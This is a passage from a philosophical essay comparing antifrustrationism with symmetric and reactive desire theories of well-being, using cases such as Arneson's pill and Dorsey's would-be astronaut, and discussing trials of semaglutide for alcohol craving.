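If some of them did lose the wish, antifrustrationism has an odd implication. Suppose the wish causes 6 units of frustration a month. A permanent patient who stops wanting her old body back after six months has suffered 6 × 6 = 36 units. A patient who wants it back for a year, until a successful operation, has suffered 6 × 12 = 72. Judged by that wish alone, the permanent patient was luckier. Smith and colleagues remark that almost nobody would choose a permanent disability over a temporary one. Antifrustrationists can explain this by counting the other desires that a permanent colostomy will continue to frustrate, including the desire not to have leaks. This seems right, but it means that losing the wish removed only part of the permanent patient's frustration.

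People also seem to judge the condition differently once they are out of it. *Misremembering Colostomies?* (Smith, Sherriff et al., 2006) surveyed 195 colostomy patients by post, 100 of whom had since had the operation reversed. The former patients rated life with a colostomy lower than the current patients did. They may have remembered it as worse than it was, as the title suggests. Or the current patients may have lowered their standards, in which case their ratings would be adaptive in Elster's sense and would change again when a better option appeared. We can't tell from the comparison which group is right, though the former patients have at least experienced both conditions.

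### A drug that weakens a craving

Unlike people who become disabled, people who seek treatment for alcohol problems often ask for their desires to change. Recent trials have tested whether semaglutide can help them. Doctors prescribe the drug for diabetes and obesity, and some patients taking it for those conditions noticed that they had also lost interest in drinking.

Klausen, Justesen and colleagues ran the largest of these trials, *Once-weekly semaglutide versus placebo in patients with alcohol use disorder* (2026). They randomly assigned 108 people in Copenhagen to a weekly injection of semaglutide or salt water for 26 weeks. All the participants had obesity, were seeking treatment for drinking, and were offered up to ten sessions of cognitive behavioural therapy. Their craving scores, on a scale from 0 to 30, fell by 9.2 points with semaglutide and 6.1 with the placebo, an adjusted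 difference of 3.1 points (95 percent confidence interval 1.2 to 5.1). The proportion of days on which they drank heavily fell by 41.1 percentage points with semaglutide and 26.4 with the placebo, an adjusted difference of 13.7, or about four days a month.

Most of the fall in craving therefore also happened without the drug, probably because of the therapy, the weekly visits and the decision to seek help. Semaglutide reduced craving further, and ratings of psychological health and general health improved modestly compared with the placebo, but overall quality of life didn't. Side effects may have offset some of the benefit, since 57 percent of those who took semaglutide had nausea, compared with 7 percent of those who took the placebo. The drug also weakened the desire for food. About a third of the semaglutide group reported a loss of appetite, which many of them may have welcomed, and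 about a quarter developed an aversion to food.

Craving scores are self-reports, so they could be biased if participants guessed which treatment they were getting. Five people left the placebo group because they had obtained semaglutide elsewhere, which suggests that some of them had guessed. A blood test confirmed that the semaglutide group was drinking less, but blood tests can't measure craving.

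A smaller trial at the University of Colorado raises the question of whether the drug removes the desire or only quiets it. Joseph Schacht and his colleagues gave 50 adults seeking treatment either semaglutide tablets or a placebo for eight weeks. AJMC's *Can Oral Semaglutide Reduce Heavy Drinking in Alcohol Use Disorder?* (2026) reports that craving in daily life fell significantly more with semaglutide. But the drug did not do significantly better than the placebo on the trial's main outcome, which was craving when researchers exposed participants to alcohol cues in the laboratory. The university's announcement, *Can Oral Semaglutide Reduce Alcohol Use?* (Kelley, 2026), leads with the reduced cravings and mentions only that "not all measures changed in controlled laboratory settings".

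The participants may still have wanted alcohol but thought about it less often when there was none around. Their desire would then have been masked, as may happen in depression. But the laboratory measure was a single question put to a small number of people, so the trial could easily have missed a real effect. In an earlier trial, a related drug, exenatide, reduced the response of reward-related brain areas to alcohol cues but didn't reduce heavy drinking overall.

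A follow-up after treatment would help settle the matter, because a desire that returns when the injections stop may never have gone away, but Klausen and colleagues collected no data on drinking after week 26. Singh and Das (2026), in *When weight-loss drugs reduce drinking*, point out that no randomized trial has yet shown a benefit that lasts after people stop taking the drug.

Even a lasting effect wouldn't help us choose between antifrustrationism and the symmetric view. Someone seeking treatment typically has a craving that conflicts with other things he wants, such as keeping his job or being sober when his children come home. Both theories imply that he, like the couple planning their honeymoon, would be better off if one of the conflicting desires went away.

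A North Carolina trial tested the drug on people who may have had no such conflict. Hendershot, Bremmer and colleagues (2025), in *Once-Weekly Semaglutide in Adults With Alcohol Use Disorder*, recruited 48 adults who met the criteria for the disorder but were neither seeking treatment nor trying to drink less. Over nine weeks, low doses of semaglutide reduced their weekly craving more than a placebo did, with a standardized effect of −0.39 (95 percent confidence interval −0.73 to −0.06), between medium and large by the researchers' benchmarks. They drank less on the days they drank, but they didn't drink on fewer days, and their depression scores didn't change significantly.

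These participants had agreed to take a drug that might make them want alcohol less, but they hadn't asked to want it less, and most of them could presumably have had a drink whenever they liked. On the symmetric view, weakening a desire they could easily satisfy was a loss to them unless it helped them in other ways, for example by protecting their health. On antifrustrationism, it wasn't a loss, and it was a gain only if it had such benefits. We can't tell from the trial which verdict is correct, because the researchers didn't ask the participants whether they were glad to want alcohol less.

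## The view that only desires a person already has give reasons

The John Rawls remark that Zinke quotes comes from a 1982 essay, which argues that theories equating a person's good with satisfaction turn people into "bare persons" who would give up any attachment for more satisfaction. The essay imagines a utilitarian society in which everyone agrees on how to rank people's situations. A situation consists of the goods a person holds (*x*) and facts about her, such as her desires and character (*y*), and a function *u*(*x*, *y*) gives her well-being. She can therefore raise her well-being by getting more goods or by changing herself. Suppose she loves quiet walks and looking after natural things, but people who love risk and rivalry have higher well-being by this measure. On this theory, she has a reason to become one of them, although she now finds their way of life distasteful.

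Brian Barry (1989), in *Utilitarianism and Preference Change*, answered that this charge depends on reading the theory to mean that people should have as many satisfied desires as possible. He found it more plausible that it is good for people to get what they actually want. He said we should be "in favor of making desires satisfied, but neutral about making satisfied desires", adapting Jan Narveson's remark that we are in favour of making people happy but neutral about making happy people.

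Barry mentions a film in which an unsuccessful songwriter makes a pact with the Devil to become a success. The Devil puts him in the body of a rock star, and somebody else takes over his old life, including his house and marriage. The songwriter complains that he hasn't got what he bargained for. Barry thinks the songwriter is right, because he wanted his own life to stay the same except that his songs would be hits.

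*Actual Preferences, Actual People* (1991), a reply to Barry, agrees that maximizing want-satisfaction as such is an unattractive aim, but for a different reason. It argues that wants belong to particular people, and that utilitarians should care about how those people's lives go. This is hard to deny, but it doesn't answer Rawls's question, because if the woman who loved quiet walks came to love rivalry, her life might go very well by her new standards.

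Rawls's charge also fits awkwardly with Elster's worry about sour grapes. *Rationality and Want-Satisfaction* (2008), a chapter that defends the value of getting what we want against both objections, points out that Elster thinks our wants drift towards what is available without our noticing. If Rawls is right, we ought to shift them the same way deliberately, and more effectively. Barry's slogan would remove the reason to do this, since nobody gains merely by acquiring wants that are easy to satisfy.

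### Proactive and reactive views

Dietz calls the two sides of this dispute proactive and reactive. On a proactive view, acquiring a new satisfied desire benefits a person directly. The symmetric view is the standard example. On the reactive view, only the satisfaction of desires she already has can benefit her.

One argument for the reactive view appeals to "direction of fit", the idea that beliefs are supposed to match the world, whereas the world is supposed to match our desires. A man who believed it had rained and hosed down the pavement to make himself right would misunderstand what beliefs are for. Dietz suggests that someone who makes himself want what he knows he can get may be making the reverse mistake, and that this can seem like cheating. But a newcomer who develops a taste for the local food doesn't seem to be cheating. Direction of fit explains what it takes to satisfy a desire,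 but it is less clear whether it determines which desires we should have.

Dietz also draws on Connie Rosati's idea that what is good for a person must be "made for" or "suited to" her. Hypnosis, brain surgery or religious indoctrination could make a woman care about all sorts of new things. Proactive theorists can say that these things would then suit her, because she would care about them. Rosati answers that this is the wrong kind of fit, since somebody has made the woman fit the things. This seems right about hypnosis but wrong about the friend who took up climbing, whose passion may have grown naturally out of her character. Rosati's idea therefore gives better grounds for discounting alien desires than for discounting all new ones.

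A third argument should appeal to anyone who adopted a desire theory because she disliked being told what is good for her. On the proactive view, acquiring satisfied desires is good for a person even if she doesn't want more of them, just as hedonists think pleasure is good for her whether or not she cares about it. Dietz thinks this makes the proactive view objective in an important sense. On the reactive view, she needs to acquire only what she already wants. Dietz connects this with David Hume's idea that reason serves the passions. Reasoning can help us get what we want, but it can't show that we ought to want something else, even satisfaction itself.

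*The Desire Machine* describes what happens if we judge a change by the desires a person has afterwards. Suppose someone could form a desire to go to Mars or a desire to take up woodworking. Each desire would favour the life that contained it, so her later desires can't decide between them. Woodworking is easier to achieve, which might break the tie. But if desires that are easier to satisfy are better, those already satisfied are best, and she should come to want whatever happens. Reactive theorists reject this tie-breaker because they don't think that being easy to satisfy is any reason to form a desire. To recommend woodworking, they have to find something she already wants that it would serve.

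### Arneson's pill

The philosopher Richard Arneson imagined that he was married to Sam, close to particular friends and relatives, and devoted to philosophy and mountain biking. Someone offers him a pill that would immediately replace all these desires with a taste for casual sex, sectarian sermons, mindless work and television, and would give him more satisfaction over his lifetime. As an invented example, suppose the total strength of his desires is now 20 for satisfied ones and 4 for frustrated ones, and after the pill would be 30 and 0. On the symmetric view, the pill raises his score from 16 to 30, so he should take it.

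Dale Dorsey used similar cases in 2019. Faith is an Air Force pilot who has long wanted to be an astronaut and would pass the last tests if she took them. She could instead take a pill that made her prefer to stay on Earth as a pilot. Dorsey thinks taking the pill would be imprudent and that Faith owes it to herself to become an astronaut. In his version of Arneson's case, a man can pursue his dreams of Olympic-quality sport with mixed success, or take a pill that makes him want only to be competent at shuffleboard. Dorsey thinks settling for shuffleboard would be a "terrible tragedy" and a poor second-best, however much satisfaction it brought. Taking the pill would not be an achievement for either Faith or the athlete.

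Losing the wish to go to space seemed harmless in Tully's case, but he had no chance of going. Faith does have a chance, so her case is a better test of whether losing a desire is as good as satisfying it. But it shares a flaw with the athlete's case, because many people admire astronauts more than other pilots, and Olympic athletes more than shuffleboard players. If a contented shuffleboard player took a pill that gave him Olympic dreams and then won a medal, fewer of us would call it a tragedy. Our reaction to Dorsey's cases may therefore depend partly on how worthwhile each goal seems, regardless of which came first.

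St. Jules's *Utilitarianism and the replaceability of desires and attachments* changes Arneson's example in a way that reduces this problem. The pill now gives the man a desire to know more about the world. He leaves Sam, his friends and his career, lives modestly, and happily spends his days reading science. He was already happy, nobody deceives him, and his life improves more by his new attitudes than it worsens by his old ones. St. Jules still thinks that if the man would rather not take the pill, taking it would be worse for him, because it is worse by the attitudes he has or would otherwise have had. On this view, which St. Jules calls preference-affecting, a large gain in well-being from new attitudes does not by itself outweigh those losses.

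The argument relies on the Platinum Rule, that we should treat others as they want us to treat them. If we force the pill on the man, he may later approve, but we act against his wishes at the time. If we leave him alone, we treat him as he wants throughout, because he never forms the attitudes that would lead him to approve of the pill.

People can be wrong about what is best for them, but St. Jules argues that this man isn't wrong just because he ignores how glad he would be after taking the pill. In ordinary mistakes of this kind, St. Jules says, a person neglects attitudes he has or will have. A young man who smokes heavily, for example, may be ignoring his own later regret. If Arneson's man refuses the pill, he neglects no such attitude, because he never becomes the contented reader. St. Jules does allow that the pill could be better for him if he would suffer badly without it or come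 to wish he had taken it.

A commenter on the essay asked why people may change their own preferences by practice if others may not change them. St. Jules answered that people who do this usually want to, so they are serving preferences they already have. That answer fits a man who practises the piano hoping to come to love it, but it doesn't obviously cover someone who develops a new passion without ever having wanted one. On a preference-affecting view, though, he need not be worse off, as long as his older preferences are satisfied as well as before.

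We could also accept that the pill is better for the man and still forbid anyone to force it on him. St. Jules finds this odd, because we would be refusing, for his sake, to do what is best for him. A rule that only forbids us to manipulate people ourselves would also give us no reason to stop somebody else from forcing him. Another compromise would let new attitudes outweigh old ones only when the gain passed some threshold. St. Jules rejects this too, because it would still impose too much on the man.

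### The hypnotized reader

Dietz finds the reactive view attractive but argues that it is hard to turn into a theory of well-being. In his main example, somebody hypnotizes a woman into wanting to own a copy of *The Song of Roland*, a medieval French epic. He thinks even reactive theorists should accept two principles:

- Post-Acquisition Benefit: once a person has acquired a desire for something, getting it benefits her.
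- Bystander Benefit: if a bystander knows that a person will acquire a desire for something and now makes sure that she gets it, this benefits her.

Whatever we think of the hypnosis, the woman now wants the book, so she has a reason to buy it, and a friend has a reason to buy it for her. The second principle applies to a friend who can't stop the hypnotist and orders the book in advance, so that it arrives when she wants it. It would be strange if ordering the book did her good only when the friend waited until after the hypnosis.

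These principles seem to conflict with the reactive view. Suppose a person's lifetime well-being is the total strength of her satisfied desires minus the total strength of her frustrated ones, counting only desires relevant to well-being. Suppose also that the new desire has strength 3. If it is relevant, the woman scores +3 with the hypnosis and the book, and 0 if everyone leaves her alone. The hypnotist has then benefited her by creating a desire and satisfying it, which reactive theorists deny. If the desire isn't relevant, she scores 0 whether or not she gets the book, so her friend doesn't benefit her by ordering it.

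To avoid both results, a reactive theorist must rank hypnosis with the book no higher than no hypnosis, but higher than hypnosis without the book. The simplest way is to score no hypnosis and hypnosis with the book at 0, and hypnosis without the book at −3, which are the scores antifrustrationism gives. A reactive theorist who wants to keep both principles without becoming an antifrustrationist has to find another solution.

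### Other ways to state the reactive view

One could say that desires with the wrong kind of cause are not relevant to well-being. This would exclude the wish for *The Song of Roland*, and perhaps a wish for a vacuum-powered haircutting device prompted by an infomercial. But then getting the book would do the hypnotized woman no good even after she had come to want it. It would also still be good for people to form as many satisfied desires as they could, provided the desires had the right kind of cause. In *The Problem of Defective Desires*, Heathwood argues that the ordinary desire theory doesn't need this restriction, because artificially aroused desires are either not defective or defective in a way the theory can accept.

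Actualists propose that we judge every possible outcome by the desires a person has in the actual outcome. Suppose the hypnotist gives the woman the desire and buys her the book, so she scores +3. If he had bought the book without hypnotizing her, she would still have scored +3, because the book would have satisfied the desire she actually has. Her score therefore comes entirely from the book rather than the hypnosis, as reactive theorists would hope.

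However, the hypnotist can still reason beforehand that she will benefit if he hypnotizes her and buys the book, and that she won't if he does neither. Dietz also finds it implausible that a book she didn't want would have benefited her. The philosopher Eden Lin has pointed out a more extreme implication, that a person could count as well off in a world where every desire she had there was frustrated. These problems matter for St. Jules, who is drawn to an actualist version of the preference-affecting view.

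Another proposal is to ignore future desires. The claim that the book will benefit the woman would then be false before the hypnosis and true afterwards. This is consistent with Post-Acquisition Benefit but not Bystander Benefit, since a friend who orders the book before the hypnosis is serving a future desire. A young man who doesn't yet care about his old age would also get no benefit from saving for it. And how well a life goes would change over time even if all the facts about that life stayed the same.

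Appealing to what people would want after careful, informed reflection doesn't help much. If we consult only an idealized version of the woman's present self, we still ignore her future desires. If we also consult idealized versions of her future self, the one who wants the book may reflect on her love of medieval epics and see nothing wrong with it.

Dietz's best attempt is Choice-relative Desire Satisfactionism. On this theory, satisfying a desire benefits a person, from the perspective of an evaluator at a given time, only if the desire's existence doesn't depend on what the evaluator does at that time. While the hypnotist is deciding whether to create the desire, he should ignore it. The friend who can't stop him should take it into account, and so should the hypnotist once the woman has it. Both principles therefore hold, and the hypnotist has no reason to hypnotize her for her own good.

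The drawback is that the theory no longer gives a single answer to how well the woman's life is going. A sister with great influence over her desires and a stranger with none could give different answers and both be right. The hypnosis also still counts as a benefit from other perspectives. The friend should think that the hypnotist is doing her some good, and so should the hypnotist when he looks back. The woman has no control over the hypnosis either, so she should look forward to it as a benefit, even though the hypnotist can't see it as one while deciding. Dietz calls this a "weird kind of paternalism", and it fits badly with the concern for autonomy that made the reactive view attractive.

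Dorsey avoids these problems by making a claim about reasons for action instead. He argues that a person has a reason of self-interest to do something if and only if it would promote what she desires independently of doing it. Faith wants to be an astronaut whether or not she takes the pill, so she has a reason to take the tests. The pill would make her want to stay on Earth, but she can't count that new desire as a reason to take it. If the theory is extended to other people, the hypnotist has no reason to make the woman want the book, but once she wants it, he has a reason to buy it for her. It is normal for reasons to change with circumstances in this way.

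But Dorsey accepts that gaining new desires that are satisfied makes a person better off overall. He must therefore say that the athlete has a self-interested reason to refuse the shuffleboard pill even though taking it would make him better off. Dietz objects that anyone who thinks the pill would be a tragedy surely thinks it would make the athlete worse off. Dorsey could perhaps answer that the tragedy is giving up the dream, and that an observer who met the athlete years later, happily playing shuffleboard, might not think he was badly off. Even so, it is hard to explain why self-interest would ever favour the option that leaves a person worse off.

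Dietz leaves reactive theorists one way to argue against the pills. There may be reasons against them that have nothing to do with well-being, such as reasons to be true to oneself or to respect another person's autonomy. But these reasons would have to be weighed against the gain in well-being, and they would have little force where a new desire conflicted with nothing the person already wanted.

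### Where antifrustrationism fits

Antifrustrationists agree with reactive theorists about creating desires but not about deleting them. The table shows what each view implies about four changes, other things being equal.

| Change | Symmetric view | Antifrustrationism | Reactive view |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satisfying an existing desire | Gain | Gain | Gain |
| Adding a satisfied desire | Gain | No difference | No gain |
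| Deleting a frustrated desire | Gain | Gain | No gain |
| Deleting a satisfied desire | Loss | No difference | Depends on the version |

Under antifrustrationism, new satisfied desires can't compensate for anything, which St. Jules considers a point in its favour. But antifrustrationists may leave a desire unmet to prevent a worse frustration. Suppose a man wants, with strength 2, to see the village he left as a child, but a visit would leave him with an incurable homesickness of strength 5. Antifrustrationists would advise him to stay away. St. Jules doesn't think such advice overrides anyone's interests, because the homesickness would have been a real desire if the man had gone.

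Arneson's pill raises the man's antifrustrationist score from −4 to 0. The whole gain comes from deleting his unmet desires, and none from his new taste for television, so a pill that deleted all his desires and gave him none in return would do just as well. St. Jules can object that his love for Sam would go unsatisfied, but antifrustrationists can't count a desire as frustrated once it is gone. Although they don't recommend forcing people to love television, they have no basic objection to making a man stop loving his wife.

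The reactive view also has trouble with the deletion of desires. Taken strictly, it implies that a heartbroken man gains nothing by getting over a woman who will never love him, unless this serves something else he wants. It usually does, since he wants to sleep, work and stop feeling miserable. But many people would think that losing the hopeless desire was itself a relief, and antifrustrationists can agree.

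Dietz makes two complaints about antifrustrationism as a way of stating the reactive view. One is that its ceiling at zero leads to pessimism. The arguments from direction of fit, alienation and autonomy didn't seem to involve a gloomy view of life, so the reactive view is less attractive than it first appeared if it requires one.

Dietz's other complaint is that antifrustrationism isn't really reactive. It replaces an objective good, satisfied desire, with an objective evil, frustrated desire, and holds that well-being consists in avoiding that evil. Dietz compares this to a negative form of hedonism on which pain is bad but pleasure isn't good. For antifrustrationists, it doesn't matter whether a person avoids frustration by getting what she wants or by ceasing to want it. This complaint seems the more important one, because it explains why antifrustrationists can reject implanting new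 desires as useless and still approve of deleting existing ones.

Handfield avoids part of the pessimism by holding that having a satisfied desire and lacking that desire are incommensurate. A fully satisfied life then need not be exactly as good as no life at all. He thinks the idea has attractive implications for the ethics of creating people. It also gives reactive theorists the conclusion they want about Kate and the red tree, that adding a satisfied desire is not an improvement.

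Views of this kind face a well-known difficulty that the philosopher John Broome called greedy neutrality. Suppose that giving a woman a new satisfied desire makes her neither better nor worse off, and that the process also gives her a mild headache. The headache is bad, so we would expect the package to be worse than leaving her alone. But if having the new desire is incommensurate with not having it, the package may also be incommensurate with leaving her alone, in which case the headache doesn't make the outcome worse overall. Handfield argues that his version of the view avoids this problem.

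St. Jules raises a different worry about the claim that we can't compare Arneson's life before the pill with his life after it. If we can't compare them, his welfare gives us no reason to force the pill on him, but also no reason to stop someone else from doing so. Arneson himself wrote that if a friend swallowed the pill by accident, we should on balance be "neither glad nor sad" for the friend's sake. Sam would probably be sad for him. To agree with Sam, antifrustrationists have to show that the pill frustrates something the man wants, and the obvious candidate is his wish to keep loving the people he loves.

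## Whether a person's own desires can rule out their removal

The man in Arneson's example wants to go on loving the people he loves, and a pill that ends his love for Sam frustrates that wish. But the pill can also remove the wish. He then no longer loves Sam and doesn't mind, so an antifrustrationist won't find an unmet desire in him. To object to the pill on his behalf, she has to say that a desire can still count after the person has lost it.

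### Desires that have come and gone

Suppose a woman wants, with strength 5, to live in the town where she grew up, and can't. She would have wanted this for forty years, but a drug erases the desire after ten. How much frustration the drug prevents depends on how we count it.

| What counts | Desire lasts 40 years | Drug erases it after 10 | Frustration prevented |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strength × all the years she holds it | 200 | 50 | 150 |
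| Strength × years from the day of the drug | 150 | 0 | 150 |
| Strength, once per desire | 5 | 5 | 0 |

If each desire counts once, whatever its duration, the drug is useless, because it can't change the fact that she has had an unmet desire. This seems wrong for a longing like hers, since it makes one homesick afternoon as bad as forty homesick years. Counting each desire once is more natural for an aim such as winning a particular race, which a person either achieves or doesn't.

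Antifrustrationists can count lost desires and still hold that removing a desire reduces frustration, as long as they count each year of frustration instead of counting each desire once. The woman's ten bad years then still count against her life, but the drug spares her the other thirty. If each desire counted only once, removing it would never end its frustration.

The two methods that count years give the same advice about the drug. They give different advice when someone wants something for a later time and loses the desire before then. Fehige and Wessels hold that desires which have come and gone still count. Wessels (2018), in *Über Wünsche von gestern, die nicht mehr Wünsche von heute sind* (roughly, "On yesterday's desires that are no longer today's"), explains why with the example of Anna, who at thirty wants a Biedermeier sideboard for her fiftieth birthday. By the time the birthday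 approaches, she would rather have the complete works of Schopenhauer. Wessels thinks that friends who gave her the sideboard would still do her some good, and her argument has two premises:

- Satisfying the desire Anna has at thirty is part of what makes Anna-at-thirty well off.
- How well off Anna is at each time in her life is part of how well off Anna is.

Wessels considers the claim about each time in Anna's life fairly uncontroversial and spends most of the essay defending the claim about Anna at thirty.

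Someone might object that Anna's desire has an unspoken condition, that she still wants the sideboard when she turns fifty. Many desires are conditional in this way. *Desires with Presuppositions* (2008), a blog post about an article by Kris McDaniel and Ben Bradley, gives the example of wanting an ice cream later if one still feels like it. If the feeling passes, the desire is cancelled rather than satisfied or frustrated. Wessels agrees that friends would do Anna no good by satisfying a desire like that, but stipulates that Anna's has no such condition. She admits that this is unrealistic for furniture. She takes a better example from Dan Egonsson, of a person with refined manners and a brain disease that is slowly making her vulgar. Such a person may well want to go on behaving politely whether or not she will still care about it.

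Wessels also denies that it is too late to do anything for Anna at thirty. People often want things to happen after their deaths, she argues, and those wishes can be fulfilled only once they, like Anna's, are in the past. Wessels wants bright flowers on her own grave and thinks her family would harm her by ordering ivy. She also thinks the sideboard would not have to change the past. If she predicted yesterday that it would rain in Münster today, today's rain makes her prediction true without causing anything to happen yesterday, and she thinks a later event can settle how well off someone was in the same way. Even if Anna now actively wants not to get a sideboard, this doesn't cancel her earlier desire, any more than Hans's wish that the sun not shine cancels Peter's wish that it should.

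Wessels's comparison with predictions shows that her view is coherent, but opponents can accept what she says about rain and deny that welfare works the same way. Bruckner, in *Present desire satisfaction and past well-being*, sides with Wessels, arguing that satisfying a desire someone no longer has improves that person's past well-being. *Past Desires and Well-being*, a 2013 Oxford talk, set out to show that desire theorists must reject this, even for desires that never depended on their own persistence. Wessels's view is an odd way to think about harm, since nobody who wanted to hurt an enemy would do it by thwarting a desire the enemy had lost.

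Wessels can explain some of this oddness. Most lost desires were probably conditional, and the rest usually have to compete with what the person wants now. At thirty, most people also want their later desires to be satisfied, whatever these turn out to be, but at fifty they care little about what they used to want. So one of Anna's own desires at thirty favours giving her the Schopenhauer. Wessels advises against passing old belongings on to friends just because they once wanted them.

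For antifrustrationists, counting lost desires as Wessels does breaks the tie between satisfying a desire and removing it. Suppose Faith, Dorsey's pilot, has wanted with strength 5 for ten years to become an astronaut one day, whatever she might come to feel about it. If she passes the tests, she gets what she wanted in each of those years, and the desire scores 0. If she takes the pill, she never gets it, and on Wessels's view the desire scores −50. An antifrustrationist who looks only at the future scores both options at 0. Counting lost desires doesn't break the tie that Fehige defended, between having a satisfied desire and never having the desire, because someone who has wanted something for ten years can't go back to never having wanted it.

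Antifrustrationists can apply the same reasoning to the prisoners Frankl described. If a man longed for months to be free one day and then stopped wanting anything, releasing him would still do him some good. But the benefit may be too small, since it depends on how long and how strongly he wanted freedom before he gave up.

### The wish to be left alone

Anna's desire for a sideboard was probably conditional on her still wanting one, but the wish to go on loving someone is not conditional in this way. A man who wanted to love Sam only for as long as he wanted to would have no objection to a pill that removed both the love and the wish. People who say they want to keep loving their husbands and wives presumably don't mean only for as long as they want to.

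Zinke considers an objection to changing people's desires that appeals to higher-order preferences, which are preferences about one's own preferences. The would-be pop star may want nobody to change her ambition, and Zinke herself has a very strong preference that no neuroscientist alter her preference not to commit suicide today. Changing a desire will often do more harm than good if it frustrates a strong higher-order preference.

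Zinke replies that one must start with the highest-order relevant preference. Before changing the girl's ambition, her parents should change her wish that nobody change it, and if she also wants that wish left alone, they should change that desire first. If no preference is highest, they should change all the relevant ones at once. Zinke concludes that this doesn't violate the higher-order preferences, because they are gone by the time anyone acts against them.

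The retired man who wants a boat can serve as a test. His wish for the boat has strength 4, and he wants one only for as long as he feels like sailing. He also wishes, with strength 6, that nobody tamper with what he wants, now or later. If we score only these two desires, and count each once, antifrustrationism gives:

| What happens | His wish to be left alone still counts | It lapses when deleted |
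|---|---|---|
| Nobody interferes | −4 | −4 |
| Someone removes only the wish for a boat | −6 | −6 |
| Someone removes the wish to be left alone, then the wish for a boat | −6 | 0 |
| Someone gives him a boat | 0 | 0 |

Zinke's reply depends on whether a desire still counts after it has been removed, which Zinke doesn't discuss. If it does, removing the man's overridden wish first achieves nothing, and he ends up worse off than if everyone had left him alone. If it doesn't, the reply works, but a thief who drugged someone into not caring about his watch before taking it could also claim to have frustrated nobody.

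Counting by years makes the protection weaker. Suppose the man would have gone on wanting a boat for another twenty years, so that removing the wish prevents 4 × 20 = 80 units of frustration. If he has wanted to be left alone for five years, overriding that wish counts for only 6 × 5 = 30 units against the removal. The removal makes things worse only if he has wanted to be left alone for more than about thirteen years. So even an antifrustrationist who counts lost desires has to give little weight to a wish formed last month, however strong it is. She can avoid this by counting each desire once, but then erasing the woman's homesickness does no good either.

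Zinke mentions one preference that nobody can remove without violating it, whatever the order of removal, namely the preference that this very preference be left alone. She answers that satisfying all the person's other preferences might outweigh this one violation. An antifrustrationist who looks only at the future could ignore the preference, since it ceases to exist the moment it is violated and the person never spends any time with it unmet.

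### Hidden and global preferences

Yu (2022) argues in *Hidden Desires* that people usually want their desires left alone, even though most have never said so and many have never thought about it. A person can desire something without thinking about it, as long as she is disposed to pursue it or to feel drawn to it when it comes to mind. Yu attributes three such desires to Faith. She wants to keep the desires that are central to her identity, to have nobody change her psychology by artificial means, and to live a meaningful life.

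Yu allows that people may not want to keep all their desires. Someone may want potato chips without wanting to go on wanting them. But a lifelong fan of the Boston Red Sox may dread no longer caring whether the team wins. A person who comes to love classical music because friends keep playing it for her isn't troubled by the change, but she would be at least a little concerned if a drug had caused it. On meaning, Yu follows Antti Kauppinen's theory that a meaningful life involves setting, working towards and achieving goals. Faith's life would be less meaningful if she gave up at the last minute for no apparent reason.

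Yu is defending the standard desire theory, a version of the symmetric view, against the objection that it gives Faith no self-interested reason to prefer space to the pill. In Yu's model, her wish to be an astronaut has strength 5, the pill would replace it with an equally strong and satisfied wish to be a pilot, and she has one hidden desire, of strength 3, to keep her dream. Critics can adjust the example so that the pill also gives her a "counter-desire" to be rid of the dream. The antifrustrationist scores are easy to add:

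| Counter-desire from the pill | Symmetric: astronaut | Symmetric: pill | Antifrustrationist: astronaut | Antifrustrationist: pill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5 + 3 = 8 | 5 − 3 = 2 | 0 | −3 |
| Strength 3 | 8 | 5 − 3 + 3 = 5 | 0 | −3 |
| Strength 6 | 8 | 5 − 3 + 6 = 8 | 0 | −3 |

If the counter-desire is twice as strong as the hidden one, the symmetric view implies that the two options are equally good for Faith. Yu accepts this, but suggests that Faith may still have reasons of self-respect to take her commitments seriously. Antifrustrationists don't have to accept it, because they hold that no implanted desire, however strong, can make up for a frustrated one.

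But all of these figures count the hidden desire as frustrated after the pill, and no longer count the dream of being an astronaut. This makes sense if the pill leaves the hidden desire in place, so that Faith wakes up sorry to have lost her dream. A more thorough pill would also remove her regret. The −3 would then become 0, and antifrustrationists would be indifferent between the pill and the space programme, unless they count desires she has lost.

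Yu concedes that if Faith had no hidden desires on either side, self-interest would give her no reason to prefer one option. Yu compares her to a small child who wants chocolate ice cream but could just as easily come to want vanilla and get that. Most adults probably have something like the desires Yu describes, though Yu supports this claim with familiar examples rather than surveys. People surely vary in how much they mind taking a pill to change how they feel, and small children and animals may have no desires about their desires. Parents who raise a daughter never to think about school act before she is old enough to want to be left alone.

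Higher-order preferences can also count in favour of removing a desire. The drinkers who sought treatment in Copenhagen presumably wanted to crave alcohol less, so weakening the craving gave them something they wanted. Yu mentions a man who strongly wants to be taller. Yu thinks the man has a self-interested reason to change that desire because nothing can satisfy it. If the man would also like to be rid of the desire, his own preferences support changing it.

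Parfit suggested giving priority to global preferences, which are about a part of one's life considered as a whole, or about one's whole life. If only global preferences count, the injection in his drug example is bad for a woman who would prefer not to live as an addict. Such a theory has a further attraction for antifrustrationists, because most everyday frustrations, such as missing a bus, would not count against a person's life.

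A global theory doesn't prevent anyone from changing the global preferences themselves, though. After taking Arneson's pill, the man might look back over his life and conclude that marriage and philosophy had kept him from television for years. If his present view is the one that counts, the pill was a success. A global theory can condemn the pill only if it gives some weight to what he thought about his life before he took it, so it too has to count lost preferences. People also differ in what they want their lives to be like. A student of Epictetus may want his life as a whole to contain very few ambitions, and would be glad to have somebody help him lose the rest.

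### When the change is too thorough

Another limit comes from Fehige and Wessels, who say that a thorough enough change in someone's desires replaces her with a different person and so doesn't benefit her. This would rule out the most drastic uses of Zinke's machine without appealing to autonomy.

This limit applies only if the person would literally cease to exist, and people often talk about identity more loosely than that. Yu's baseball fan may say that she would no longer be herself if she stopped caring about the Red Sox, but she would still have her memories and her children. Philosophers disagree about when a person ceases to exist. Some think that a person lasts as long as her memories and character are sufficiently continuous. On that view, a complete change of desires might replace her, at least if enough of the rest of her psychology changed too. Others think that she lasts as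 long as her living body does, so no change of desires could replace her.

The limit is also easy to evade by removing desires gradually. Suppose somebody removes one of a woman's desires each month for ten years. No single removal replaces her with a different person, and the total change is about as large as what people ordinarily undergo between the ages of ten and thirty. If slow change preserves identity, she still exists at the end, wanting only what she has, and Fehige and Wessels's limit gives no reason to object.

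Even if a change replaces someone, antifrustrationists may not be able to deny that it benefits her. Suppose the drug for homesickness is so drastic that the woman who took it no longer exists, and a contented stranger now has her body. Her life contained ten years of homesickness instead of forty, and so 50 units of frustration instead of 200. A symmetric theorist can say that she loses all the satisfied desires she would have had, and that the stranger's satisfactions don't benefit her. Antifrustrationists don't count satisfied desires as a gain, so they can't call this a loss. They have to find a desire of hers that replacing her frustrated, and they have to do the same to explain why killing is bad for its victim.

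### Killing

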